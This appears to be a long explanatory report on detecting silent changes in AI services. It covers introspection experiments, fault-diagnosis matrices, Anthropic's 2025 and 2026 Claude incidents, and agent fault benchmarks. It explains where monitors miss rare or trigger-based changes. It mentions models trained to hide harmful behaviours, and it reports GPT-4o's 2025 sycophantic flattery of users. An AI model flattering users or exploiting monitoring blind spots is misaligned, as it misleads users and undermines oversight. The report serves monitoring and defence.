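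The model could still describe what it did. When asked which ingredients it would use, it gave answers that predicted its own recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. But the training that changed its behaviour had also damaged its knowledge of normal cooking, the standard it would need to compare that behaviour with. Before training, when it described how a chef would make a dish, it included at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes. Afterwards, the figure was 36% or 14%, depending on the training method.

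### Detecting concepts that researchers inject

Other experiments test whether a model can detect a disturbance inside itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the resulting vector to the model's activations during a new conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one.

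An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the concept. This lower figure is more relevant to silent changes, because they come without a warning.

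In later experiments, models detected that something was wrong more reliably than they identified what it was. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models. One model reported an injection in 54% of coherent answers at the best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Some of the detections are also doubtful, because at many layers the model was just as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection. At one of the better settings, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

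How well a model detects injections depends heavily on its prompt and training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised one model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that before the training that turned it into an assistant, Google's Gemma 3 27B could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. In the finished model, removing an internal direction linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. An update meant to change how a model refuses requests could therefore also change how well it detects disturbances.

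Edits to a model's written reasoning are a more realistic kind of tampering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the reasoning of four open-weight models. When warned, the models usually detected the changes only slightly better than chance, and they often missed the removal of the entire second half of the reasoning. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. They detected edits to another model's reasoning about as well as edits to their own, so they were probably reacting to odd text in general. Leading proprietary models may do better, but their providers don't let outsiders edit the reasoning.

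Another of Lindsey's experiments is a small example of the shared-fault problem. He put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The model appears to have checked its output against a trace of its earlier activations, and the check passed once he had altered both.

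An injection also leaves the weights intact, so an otherwise normal network processes the disturbed activations. But a silent change to the weights alters the network that would have to detect it, and there may be no unaffected part of the conversation to compare with.

### Why a model needs a record of its earlier self

Suppose an update replaces a model's weights θ0 with θ1. In a new conversation with no stored memory, its answer to the question "Have you changed since last month?" is a random draw from

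P(answer | question, θ1)

The old weights θ0 do not appear in this expression, so a model that received θ1 yesterday gives each answer with the same probability as a model that has always had θ1. We therefore cannot tell from a model's answer which history it has, however good its introspection is.

A model's weights can contain traces of its past without anything marking them as old. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. As a result, the models' descriptions of themselves partly presented their earlier behaviour as current.

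Outside training can help a changed model report how it differs from the original. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of variants of one starting model, giving each a hidden interest in a topic that showed only when the variant was given a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made the variants name their topics. On 100 new variants of a Qwen model, answers with the adapter scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 when the variants were asked without it. The adapter never recovered the secret code, and it was almost useless on variants trained on news stories.

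Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a similar adapter on more varied behaviours. They tested it on AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models, each with a harmful behaviour it was trained not to admit. An AI investigator identified 59% of the behaviours with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The adapter plausibly works as a kind of record of the starting model, since in a separate test of two behaviours, it reported them in 22% to 26% of answers when they were new, but in only 8% to 10% when the starting model already had them. It also often reported behaviours that a model did not have, especially when applied to the unmodified starting model.

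| Experiment | What the system reports | What provides the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | A difference from its earlier body | Its stored self-model |
| Bozoukov and colleagues | A present trait | Nothing |
| Vaugrante and colleagues | A present trait, at three stages | The researchers' records |
| Lindsey | A present disturbance | The rest of the conversation |
| Shenoy and colleagues | A trait acquired in fine-tuning | An adapter trained on variants of the starting model |

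The harness can keep a simpler record without access to the weights. It can store the model's old answers to probe inputs, collect new ones in fresh conversations, and show the model both sets. Logs of completed tasks can add earlier success rates, and version numbers can show when a component changed. An agent's own notes are less reliable, because an agent that has become careless may also describe its work as thorough. The operator should therefore keep the record where the agent cannot rewrite it.

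With such a record, something other than the model can make the comparison, so the model doesn't have to introspect. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, an outside model given the same behavioural history predicted the tested model's behaviour better than the tested model did, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. An outside judge also doesn't rely on the changed weights to assess the change.

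Recognising that a difference is a fault requires a statement of what the system should do. Suppose the record shows that a model now refuses 8% of requests, up from 3%. The provider may have tightened its policy, or an update may have had a side effect. The model's answers alone could not show which happened, though a list of approved changes could. None of the self-report or injection experiments tests whether a model can recognise a fault. Vaugrante and colleagues came closest by collecting models' self-ratings on general standards such as honesty. Those standards would not help a model recognise that it had started to use last year's price list.

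For some skills, problems with known answers can provide a standard for detecting change. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that edited its own weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. Under one procedure, the model tested each edit on a separate set of practice problems and could withdraw the edit before it took effect. A lower score would reveal a harmful edit regardless of how the model described itself, but only if the edit affected the skill that those problems test.

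## Finding which part has changed

An operator who knows that an AI service has changed still has to find the part responsible. The usual approach is to run several checks that depend on different parts and see which raise an alarm. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) defines one fault as isolable from another if some residual responds to the first but not to the second. A fault signature matrix records these responses, with a row for each check and a column for each fault. Each entry is 1 if the check responds to the fault and 0 if it doesn't. A fault's column is its signature.

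### A signature matrix for an AI service

Suppose a company that runs its own model considers four possible causes of an alarm: the weights, the serving software, the harness and the mix of user requests. (A new mix of requests is a disturbance, but the company still needs to know whether it explains the alarm.) The company has four checks:

- An API probe sends fixed questions straight to the model, bypassing the harness.
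- A weight checksum is a short code computed from the file of weights. It changes if any part of the file changes.
- A product probe sends fixed tasks through the whole product, as a user would.
- Input statistics compare users' current requests with earlier ones.

| Check | Weights | Serving software | Harness | Input mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API probe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight checksum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
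| Product probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns all differ, so the checks can identify the cause when only one part has changed. If both probes raise an alarm and the checksum still matches, the serving software has changed. If only the product probe raises an alarm, the harness has changed.

Two causes at once are harder to identify, because a check raises an alarm if either cause would set it off. A weight fault combined with a harness fault therefore gives the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, the same pattern as a weight fault alone. The company would discover the harness fault only after repairing the weights, when the product probe kept raising an alarm. The four causes can occur in 15 combinations, which produce only seven patterns.

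A system has strong isolability if each fault has its own residual that no other fault affects. The matrix is then diagonal, and Varga notes in the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) that this makes it possible to isolate any number of simultaneous faults. The company could get close by adding two checks. A checksum of the harness's prompts and settings would change only when the harness changed. The outputs of a small test model with its own weights, running on the same servers, would change only when the serving software changed. Neither check is perfect. For example, if a tool that the harness calls over the internet changes, the harness can behave differently while its files stay the same.

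Customers of a hosted model can run fewer checks. They can't compute a checksum of weights they don't hold, and without it, a change to the weights and a change to the serving software produce the same results on the remaining checks. Sending more probes would make customers more certain that something had changed, but would not show which of the two it was.

### Reiter's method: reasoning from conflicts

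To fill in the matrix, someone has to predict how every check responds to every fault. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, showed how to do without such predictions, using only a description of how healthy parts behave. The description (SD) consists of logical statements such as "if this part is not abnormal, its output is the sum of its inputs". Write OBS for what someone observed and AB(c) for "part c is abnormal". A set of parts C is a conflict set if

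SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) for every c in C} is inconsistent

The observations rule out that all the parts in C are healthy, so at least one is faulty. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts whose failure would explain the observations. More exactly, the observations are consistent with every part outside the set being healthy, but would not be if any part were removed from the set.

Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if no member can be left out.

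Suppose both of the company's probes raise an alarm, and nobody has yet run the checksum. The API probe depends on the weights and the serving software, and the product probe on those two and the harness. The conflict sets are

{weights, software} and {weights, software, harness}

The weights and the software each belong to both conflict sets, so {weights} and {software} are both diagnoses. The harness alone is not a diagnosis, because it doesn't explain the first conflict. The set {weights, harness} hits both conflicts but isn't minimal, because {weights} alone hits both. The product probe's alarm adds nothing to the diagnosis, because the second conflict set contains all of the first. If the input statistics also raise an alarm, they add the conflict {input mix}, and the diagnoses become {weights, input mix} and {software, input mix}.

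The next step is to choose a check that divides the remaining suspected parts, in this case the weight checksum. If the checksum no longer matches, the mismatch adds the conflict {weights}, and only one diagnosis is left.

Reiter's procedure finds the smallest diagnoses first, so an engineer can stop before it reaches unlikely combinations. (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected the published procedure, which could miss some diagnoses.) Reiter justified preferring single faults on the grounds that parts normally fail independently. If each part has a 1% chance of being faulty, a fault in one given part is about a hundred times as likely as simultaneous faults in two given parts. That reasoning is weaker for AI services, because companies often release new weights and a new harness together.

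### When a quiet check clears a suspect

Conflicts come only from checks that raise an alarm. Reading a signature also uses the quiet checks, and the two methods can therefore disagree. Cordier, Dague and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, trace the disagreement to a hidden assumption, using a small calculating device that Reiter had also analysed. It has three multipliers and two adders:

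f = ac + bd and g = bd + ce

The inputs are a = 2, b = 2, c = 3, d = 3 and e = 2, so each product should be 6 and both outputs should be 12. The device returns f = 10 and g = 12.

If an engineer assumes that a correct g means every part that helps produce it is working, the fault must be in the multiplier for ac or the first adder, which affect only f. Reiter's method gives two more diagnoses, each with two faults. In one, the multiplier for bd returns 4 and the multiplier for ce returns 8. Then f is 10, but g is still 12 because the two errors cancel.

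Control engineers usually assume that a fault triggers every check it is involved in and that faults never cancel each other out. Cordier and colleagues, who call these the exoneration and no-compensation assumptions, proved that the two methods give the same diagnoses as long as both make these assumptions or neither does. They also suggest a compromise, in which the matrix has a 1 where a fault is certain to trigger a check and an X where it only may. A check that isn't triggered then rules out a fault only if the entry is 1.

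In the company's matrix, the entry for the checksum and the weights is very nearly a 1, since any change to the weights file changes the checksum. A matching checksum shows that the file on disk is unchanged, but a server may still have loaded it incorrectly. The entries for the probes are all X, because a probe may not be sensitive to a particular change, or may be very unlikely to trigger a fault that affects few requests. The next table shows how much difference this choice makes.

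| Checks that raise an alarm | Diagnosis if quiet checks clear suspects | Diagnosis if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Both probes | Software | Weights, or software |
| Product probe only | Harness | Weights, software, or harness |
| Checksum only | No listed fault fits | Weights |

The situation in the last row is ordinary. A small update to the weights may leave the answers to all the probes unchanged, and an engineer who required an exact match with a signature would then find no explanation for the alarm.

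When a check raises no alarm, an engineer can lower the estimated probability of the faults it is meant to detect without ruling them out. Suppose only the product probe raises an alarm, and the weights, software and harness were equally likely to be at fault beforehand. If the API probe detects 95% of the weight and software faults that trigger the product probe, the absence of an API alarm raises the probability of a harness fault from 33% to 91%. If it detects only 60% of them, the probability rises to 56%. The company therefore needs to know how often the check misses real faults, which it can measure by deliberately introducing faults on a test system.

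### Three overlapping bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made its Claude models give worse answers. All three belong in the serving software column of the company's matrix, so even someone who read the matrix perfectly could not have used it to tell them apart.

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which summarises Anthropic's technical account, describes how some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers on 5 August. These servers were set up for a coming version that could process longer texts. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's message had been misrouted, their later messages tended to go to the same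 wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

The second bug began on 25 August. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU processors occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. This caused the Thai and Chinese characters in English answers, as well as obvious syntax errors in programs.

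The third problem began at almost the same time, when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens. The code triggered a fault in the compiler, the program that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the TPU. The fault sometimes removed the most probable token from the options.

| Observation | Misrouting | Wrong server setting | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 affected | Yes | Yes | Probably |
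| Opus 4 and 4.1 affected | No | Yes | No |
| Haiku 3.5 affected | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms affected | Slightly | No | No |
| Foreign characters in English answers | No | Yes | No |

With this finer matrix, a complaint about Haiku 3.5 points to the compiler, and stray Thai characters point to the server setting. A complaint that Sonnet 4 had become worse fits any of the three bugs. At the time, Anthropic had only the mixture of complaints, not the matrix. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the complaints suggested no single cause because the bugs produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates".

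Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem users were noticing because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, the company explains in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. Engineers also often could not examine the bad answers, because privacy controls limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which could catch misrouting that a test sent to a correctly configured server would miss.

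The compiler fault is a real example of compensation. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related bug that sometimes dropped a token at temperature zero. The workaround also hid the deeper fault, so eight months of normal behaviour did not show that the compiler was sound. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, and the deeper fault appeared. It was also hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution.

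Users supplied much of the evidence. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect online reports with its recent infrastructure changes and did not immediately see the link. Comparing a dated list of changes with a daily count of complaints would have made the traffic change one of the first things to check. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that "helped us identify and isolate these bugs". The Decoder likewise reported that the team found the causes only after numerous reports from the community. Anthropic fixed the misrouting and the server setting between 2 and 4 September, though the routing fix took until 18 September to reach every platform. It has since added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment.

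### Three product changes in 2026

The following spring, users again complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes to the harness; this time, the weights and the serving software were sound. The harness changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because Claude sometimes thought for so long in high mode that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March, it changed the harness to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, so that old sessions would resume faster. A bug made the harness delete the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. On 16 April,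 Anthropic added instructions to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed a longer reply.

The first three rows of the table give Anthropic's account. The others follow from how each change worked.

| | Lower effort | Deleted reasoning | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in 2026 | 4 March to 7 April | 26 March to 10 April | 16 to 20 April |
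| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those two and Opus 4.7 |
| Symptom | Seemed less intelligent | Forgetful, repetitive, odd choice of tools | Worse code |
| API probe | No change | No change | No change |
| Product probe in a new session | May respond | No change | May respond |
| Product probe in a session left idle for over an hour | May respond | May respond | May respond |
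| Expected effect on use of quotas | Lower | Higher | Lower |

Anthropic could confirm immediately that the API was unaffected. An unaffected API combined with complaints about the product indicates a fault in the harness. But a harness has many parts, and Anthropic took until 20 April to find and reverse all three changes.

Testing failed for different reasons with different changes. Anthropic's tests had detected a slight loss of intelligence at medium effort, which the company accepted in return for speed and later called the wrong tradeoff. It had explained this change in a message inside the product, so it was hardly silent, though most users kept the new default. The length limits passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

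Code reviews by people and by AI, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the deletion bug. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could not reproduce it even on the public version. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that many staff used different builds from the public. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

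The bug had a side effect that was easier to measure than forgetfulness. Anthropic's servers cache the text of recent requests to avoid processing it again. Each deletion changed the text, so it no longer matched the cached copy and the servers had to reprocess much of it. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that users were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. A monitor could have subtracted the predicted quota use for a given workload from the actual use and treated the difference as a residual. This can be calculated without judging whether an answer is good. The residual's sign also helps isolate the cause, because the other two changes should have reduced the number of tokens used.

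However, lower effort and failed caching were both in effect from 26 March to 7 April, and their effects on the quota could partly cancel each other out. A better residual would be the share of text that the servers could reuse from the cache, recorded separately for sessions that had been idle, because the other changes should hardly affect it.

Anthropic released the length limits on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Users who switched to that model got changes to the weights and the harness together, and the matrix shows that a change in the weights can hide one in the harness. Anthropic separated the two effects by also testing the prompt on the older Opus 4.6, where it found the same 3% drop. Testing one line at a time can still miss lines that do harm only in combination. Anthropic blamed the length limits in combination with other prompt changes, and a prompt with 20 optional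 lines has over a million possible combinations.

Anthropic said that users who sent reports through the program's feedback command, or who posted specific, reproducible examples, made it possible to find the problems. One user, Stella Laurenzo, built a baseline from her own records. According to InfoQ, her audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls showed that Claude had moved from researching before it acted to editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found. A change in her projects or in what the program recorded could also have shifted the figures.

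A matrix can only identify faults that someone has listed. Users also told InfoQ's sources that Claude Code was sending more tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. Anthropic's account does not mention this. On the four original checks, it would look the same as any other harness fault, so an engineer who had listed only the three known changes could have blamed one of them. The dates allow a partial test of that list. If it was complete, complaints from users with the corrected version should have eased between 10 and 16 April, when none of the three changes was active.

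### Faults in agent systems

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults, drawn from 13,602 reports and corrections in 40 open-source projects, into 34 types. The most common root causes were data in a format the receiving part did not expect (28.0%) and changes in external packages the software depends on (21.9%). In a survey of 145 practitioners, 83.8% said these types covered the faults they had met.

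The sample comes mostly from frameworks for building agents, and only 37 of the faults were in finished applications. It also includes only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so silent ones are probably underrepresented. Shah and colleagues found that weak error handling and sparse logs often turned simple mistakes into faults that were hard to trace.

Tracing a fault through an agent's work is difficult because the first error may come long before the visible failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes agent accuracy, the share of cases in which a method names the right agent, from step accuracy, the share in which it finds the exact step. The failed runs in one recent collection, described in *CoLFA* (2026), average 156 steps, so a random guess at the step would be right less than 1% of the time. *Towards Risk-free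 AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that even leading models rarely found the right step on Who&When, an earlier benchmark.

One method in that overview, AgentRx, resembles analytical redundancy. A language model writes conditions that a correct run should satisfy, the method checks every step against them, and a second stage then judges where the run went wrong. More complete records also help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites improvements of up to 76.5% when a method had access to the agents' inputs and surroundings as well as their outputs.

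These studies mostly concern mistakes in an agent's own reasoning or actions. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead tested how well language models diagnose faults in the software around an agent's model. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five systems in which several agents cooperate on tasks such as writing a book or querying a database. They ran each system on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten injected faults, which gave 275 records. They then removed all signs of the injection from the records and asked language models to name the fault and the component responsible.

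Four small models from the Qwen family, with up to 14 billion parameters, named the right fault first in 13.6% to 19.2% of the faulty runs. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested, did so in 24.8%. Random guessing would be right 9% of the time. The models named the right component in 20% to 31% of cases, and got both the fault and the component right in 8% to 22%.

Some faults were much harder to identify than others. The table shows in how many of 25 runs a model's first three guesses included the right fault.

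| Injected fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 20 | 23 |
| Reply from another agent delayed | 13 | 7 |
| Tool delayed by 15 seconds | 9 | 11 |
| Same call repeated | 6 | 2 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Wrong tool called | 5 | 3 |
| Tool's output corrupted | 5 | 4 |
| Safety check bypassed | 1 | 1 |
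| Oversized text added to the model's input | 1 | 0 |

Faults that produced an error message were easy to detect, but they are also the least silent. Some of the poor results reflect the limits of the models used as detectors more than the difficulty of the faults. For example, a short program could find three identical calls in a row by counting them in the record. The researchers left such a rule-based detector to future work. They also didn't test any of the leading proprietary models, which may do better.

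Comparison with a healthy run helped identify some faults. When given a fault-free run on the same input, Qwen3-14B had the right fault among its first three guesses 10.7 percentage points more often overall. The gain was 55 points for oversized text and 35 for slow tools, where the model could compare sizes and durations directly. The smallest models gained less, at 3.9 and 4.9 points.

The reference run did not help identify a bypassed safety check, and it lowered the score for identifying corrupted outputs by 5 to 15 points. A forged approval looks like a genuine one, and the reference run may contain an approval at the same place, so the detector must know which requests the policy forbids. A corrupted answer from a tool may be as plausible as the right one, so a difference between the two runs doesn't show which is wrong.

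Diagnosis is also easier in the benchmark than it was in either Claude incident. Each run contains only one injected fault, and every agent uses the same model at temperature zero, so the healthy run closely matches the faulty one. In a live service, faults can overlap, and two healthy runs on the same input may take different routes.

Replaying a run with one part changed can give stronger evidence than reading its record. *TelemetrySuffBench* describes a method, REFLECT, that applies a small correction for each suspected cause and runs the task again. If the failure disappears, that cause becomes much more likely, though engineers may need to repeat the test several times because of random sampling. Anthropic applied the same principle when it removed single lines from a prompt. If an agent has already sent messages or altered files, however, engineers first have to recreate the environment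 in which it originally acted.

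## Changes that leave no trace in the monitored signals

The argument that monitors must miss some changes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An alarm needs a gap between what a monitor observes and what it predicts.
2. Some changes leave every monitored signal as predicted.
3. Monitors sample only a few of the inputs a system can receive.
4. So some changes raise no alarm.

Almost by definition, a monitor can detect a change only if there is a gap between a signal's predicted and observed values. A noisy monitor also raises alarms without a gap, but it does so equally often whether or not the system has changed. The conclusion that some changes are undetectable therefore depends on whether any real changes leave every monitored signal as predicted. Sparse sampling, the usual reason given for expecting such changes, proves little by itself, because a few probes can be enough to detect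 a change that affects nearly every input.

### Why a single letter can work as a probe

Changes to a model's weights usually affect nearly every input. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gives this as the reason to expect its one-letter probe to work, noting that fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter all of the weights and that training in one subject is known to change answers in others. Its experiments support this. The fine-tuning data were ordinary conversations with no particular connection to the letter "x", and a 33-token prompt did only about one percentage point better than the single letter. If most changes affected only particular inputs, the choice of prompt should have mattered more.

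The same paper argues that the vast majority of realistic changes involve a model's weights and should therefore show in the first token, but publicly explained incidents don't fit this well. None of the six problems Anthropic traced in 2025 and 2026 was a change to the weights. Chauvin and colleagues also mention three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with modified system prompts because of rogue employees or bad updates. These cases aren't a fair sample, since companies may explain a wrong setting more readily than a change in training, but they show that changes outside the weights can matter a great deal.

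A routing rule can leave most inputs unaffected. Suppose a provider starts sending every request that mentions a tax form to a cheaper model. All other requests still go through the same weights, so a probe that doesn't mention a tax form can't detect the change, however sensitive it is.

Whether a conditional instruction leaves a trace can depend on when it is added to the system prompt. If the prompt always includes "when users ask about a competitor, recommend our product", the model processes that sentence with every request, which may slightly shift the log probabilities of unrelated answers, although their text will usually stay the same. If the harness inserts the sentence only when a user names a competitor, the log probabilities of other answers don't change either.

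### A change that affects one input in a million

Suppose a change affects one input in a million. The probability that n random probes all miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

If a change affects one request in a million, a monitor that sends 100,000 random probes has about a 90% chance of missing every affected input. It needs about 3 million probes for a 95% chance of hitting at least one. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would give about ten affected answers daily.

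Sending the same 100,000 probes again the next day won't detect the change if none of them is an affected input. Drawing 100,000 new probes every day would reach 3 million in a month, but each new probe needs a known-good answer for comparison. The operator has to store millions of these answers in advance or run an archived copy of the system alongside the current one.

Even then, the affected answers would be hard to pick out. If the comparison wrongly flags one unaffected answer in 10,000, then 3 million probes produce about 300 false alarms and three real ones.

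Random probes are even less useful against a trigger that ordinary users never type. Almost no requests are affected until someone uses the trigger on purpose, so the average number of affected requests is a poor measure of the possible harm.

An operator with access to the harness can instead read its rules and write probes for each one. Twenty routing rules need about 40 probes, because each rule needs one that meets its condition and one that doesn't. A single probe in a session left idle for over an hour might have exposed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, but only someone who knew the harness treated such sessions differently would have thought to try it.

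Reviewing the code can reveal such conditions. Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered one known bug, so it is weak evidence of how many others the reviewer would find or how many false alarms it would raise. Code review also takes staff time at every update, and it can't reveal a condition that the model learned in training, because that condition exists only in the model's weights.

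### When feedback hides a fault

A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example has cruise control set to a speed of 10, which takes a commanded push of 1 when the engine is healthy. The engine then loses 20% of its power. The speed starts to drop, so the controller raises the command to 1.25. The engine delivers 80% of that, which is 1, and the speed returns to 10.

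After the brief dip, a monitor that checks only the speed finds nothing wrong. A monitor that checks the command finds that the controller is working 25% harder. The parity residual also reveals the fault, because it includes the command:

r = 10 − 0.9 × 10 − 1.25 = −0.25

*Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally makes a fault harder to detect by weakening its effect. *Diagnosis of fault modes masked by control loops* (Sconyers, Lee and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in autonomous hovercraft and warned that control loops can mask even severe faults.

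Compensation also uses up the system's reserves. If the largest possible command is 1.5, the cruise control can hold the speed only until the engine is down to two-thirds of its power. After that the speed drops, and a decline hidden for months can look like a sudden failure.

Retries have the same effect in AI systems. Suppose a coding agent keeps trying until its program passes a set of tests, and its chance of success on each independent attempt falls from 90% to 72%. Every finished program still passes, but the average number of attempts rises by 25%, from 1.11 to 1.39. Something similar can happen within a single attempt. Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted by Willison, so an evaluation of final answers can miss a fault that makes those mistakes more frequent.

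People can also mask a change by compensating for it. If a model's draft reports start to contain eight errors each instead of five, careful editors can keep the published reports just as accurate by spending longer on them. The change would show up in the number of corrections. When the editors are too busy to spend the extra time, some of the extra errors will reach readers.

Longer reasoning is a less certain example. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, compared reasoning models with versions stored at lower precision. The table gives some of their results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. GPTQ and HQQ are two methods of reducing precision.

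| Version | Average score on six reasoning benchmarks | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 74.8 | n/a |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 74.6 | +4% |
| 4-bit, simple rounding | 75.6 | +43% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 74.7 | +19% |
| 3-bit, HQQ | 64.4 | +60% |

The 4-bit version made by simple rounding used 43% more reasoning tokens, but an operator who checked only the scores would have noticed nothing unusual. The benchmarks had 530 questions in all, so score differences of a point or so could easily be chance, but the increase in tokens is much larger. The extra tokens can also cancel the savings expected from low precision. A smaller Qwen model took 292 seconds to complete one benchmark in a 4-bit version and 285 seconds in the original, even though 4-bit software generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in a separate speed test.

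The extra reasoning seems to be more wasted effort than compensation for the models' damaged weights. Lian and colleagues found that the quantised models often repeated or rechecked earlier steps without becoming more accurate. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that heavily quantised models often reached a correct intermediate answer but failed to commit to it. Reducing the probability of 50 words typical of overthinking shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% and gave a better balance between accuracy and compute. The number of tokens is therefore a useful sign of a change, whether or not the extra reasoning helps.

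A system's effort is usually easy to monitor, because logs and bills often already record attempts and tokens. The main drawback is false alarms, since harder questions make even a model that hasn't changed reason for longer. Comparing effort on a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem, but those tasks may not exercise the part that has changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Checking more conversations won't reveal a change in a quality that nobody assesses. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that was markedly more sycophantic than the version it replaced. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests.

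OpenAI's standard review included automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Internal experts talked with the model to judge how it behaved. Finally, an A/B test gave the new version to a small number of ChatGPT users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

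The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive test results than to the experts' unease, and later said the launch was the wrong call.

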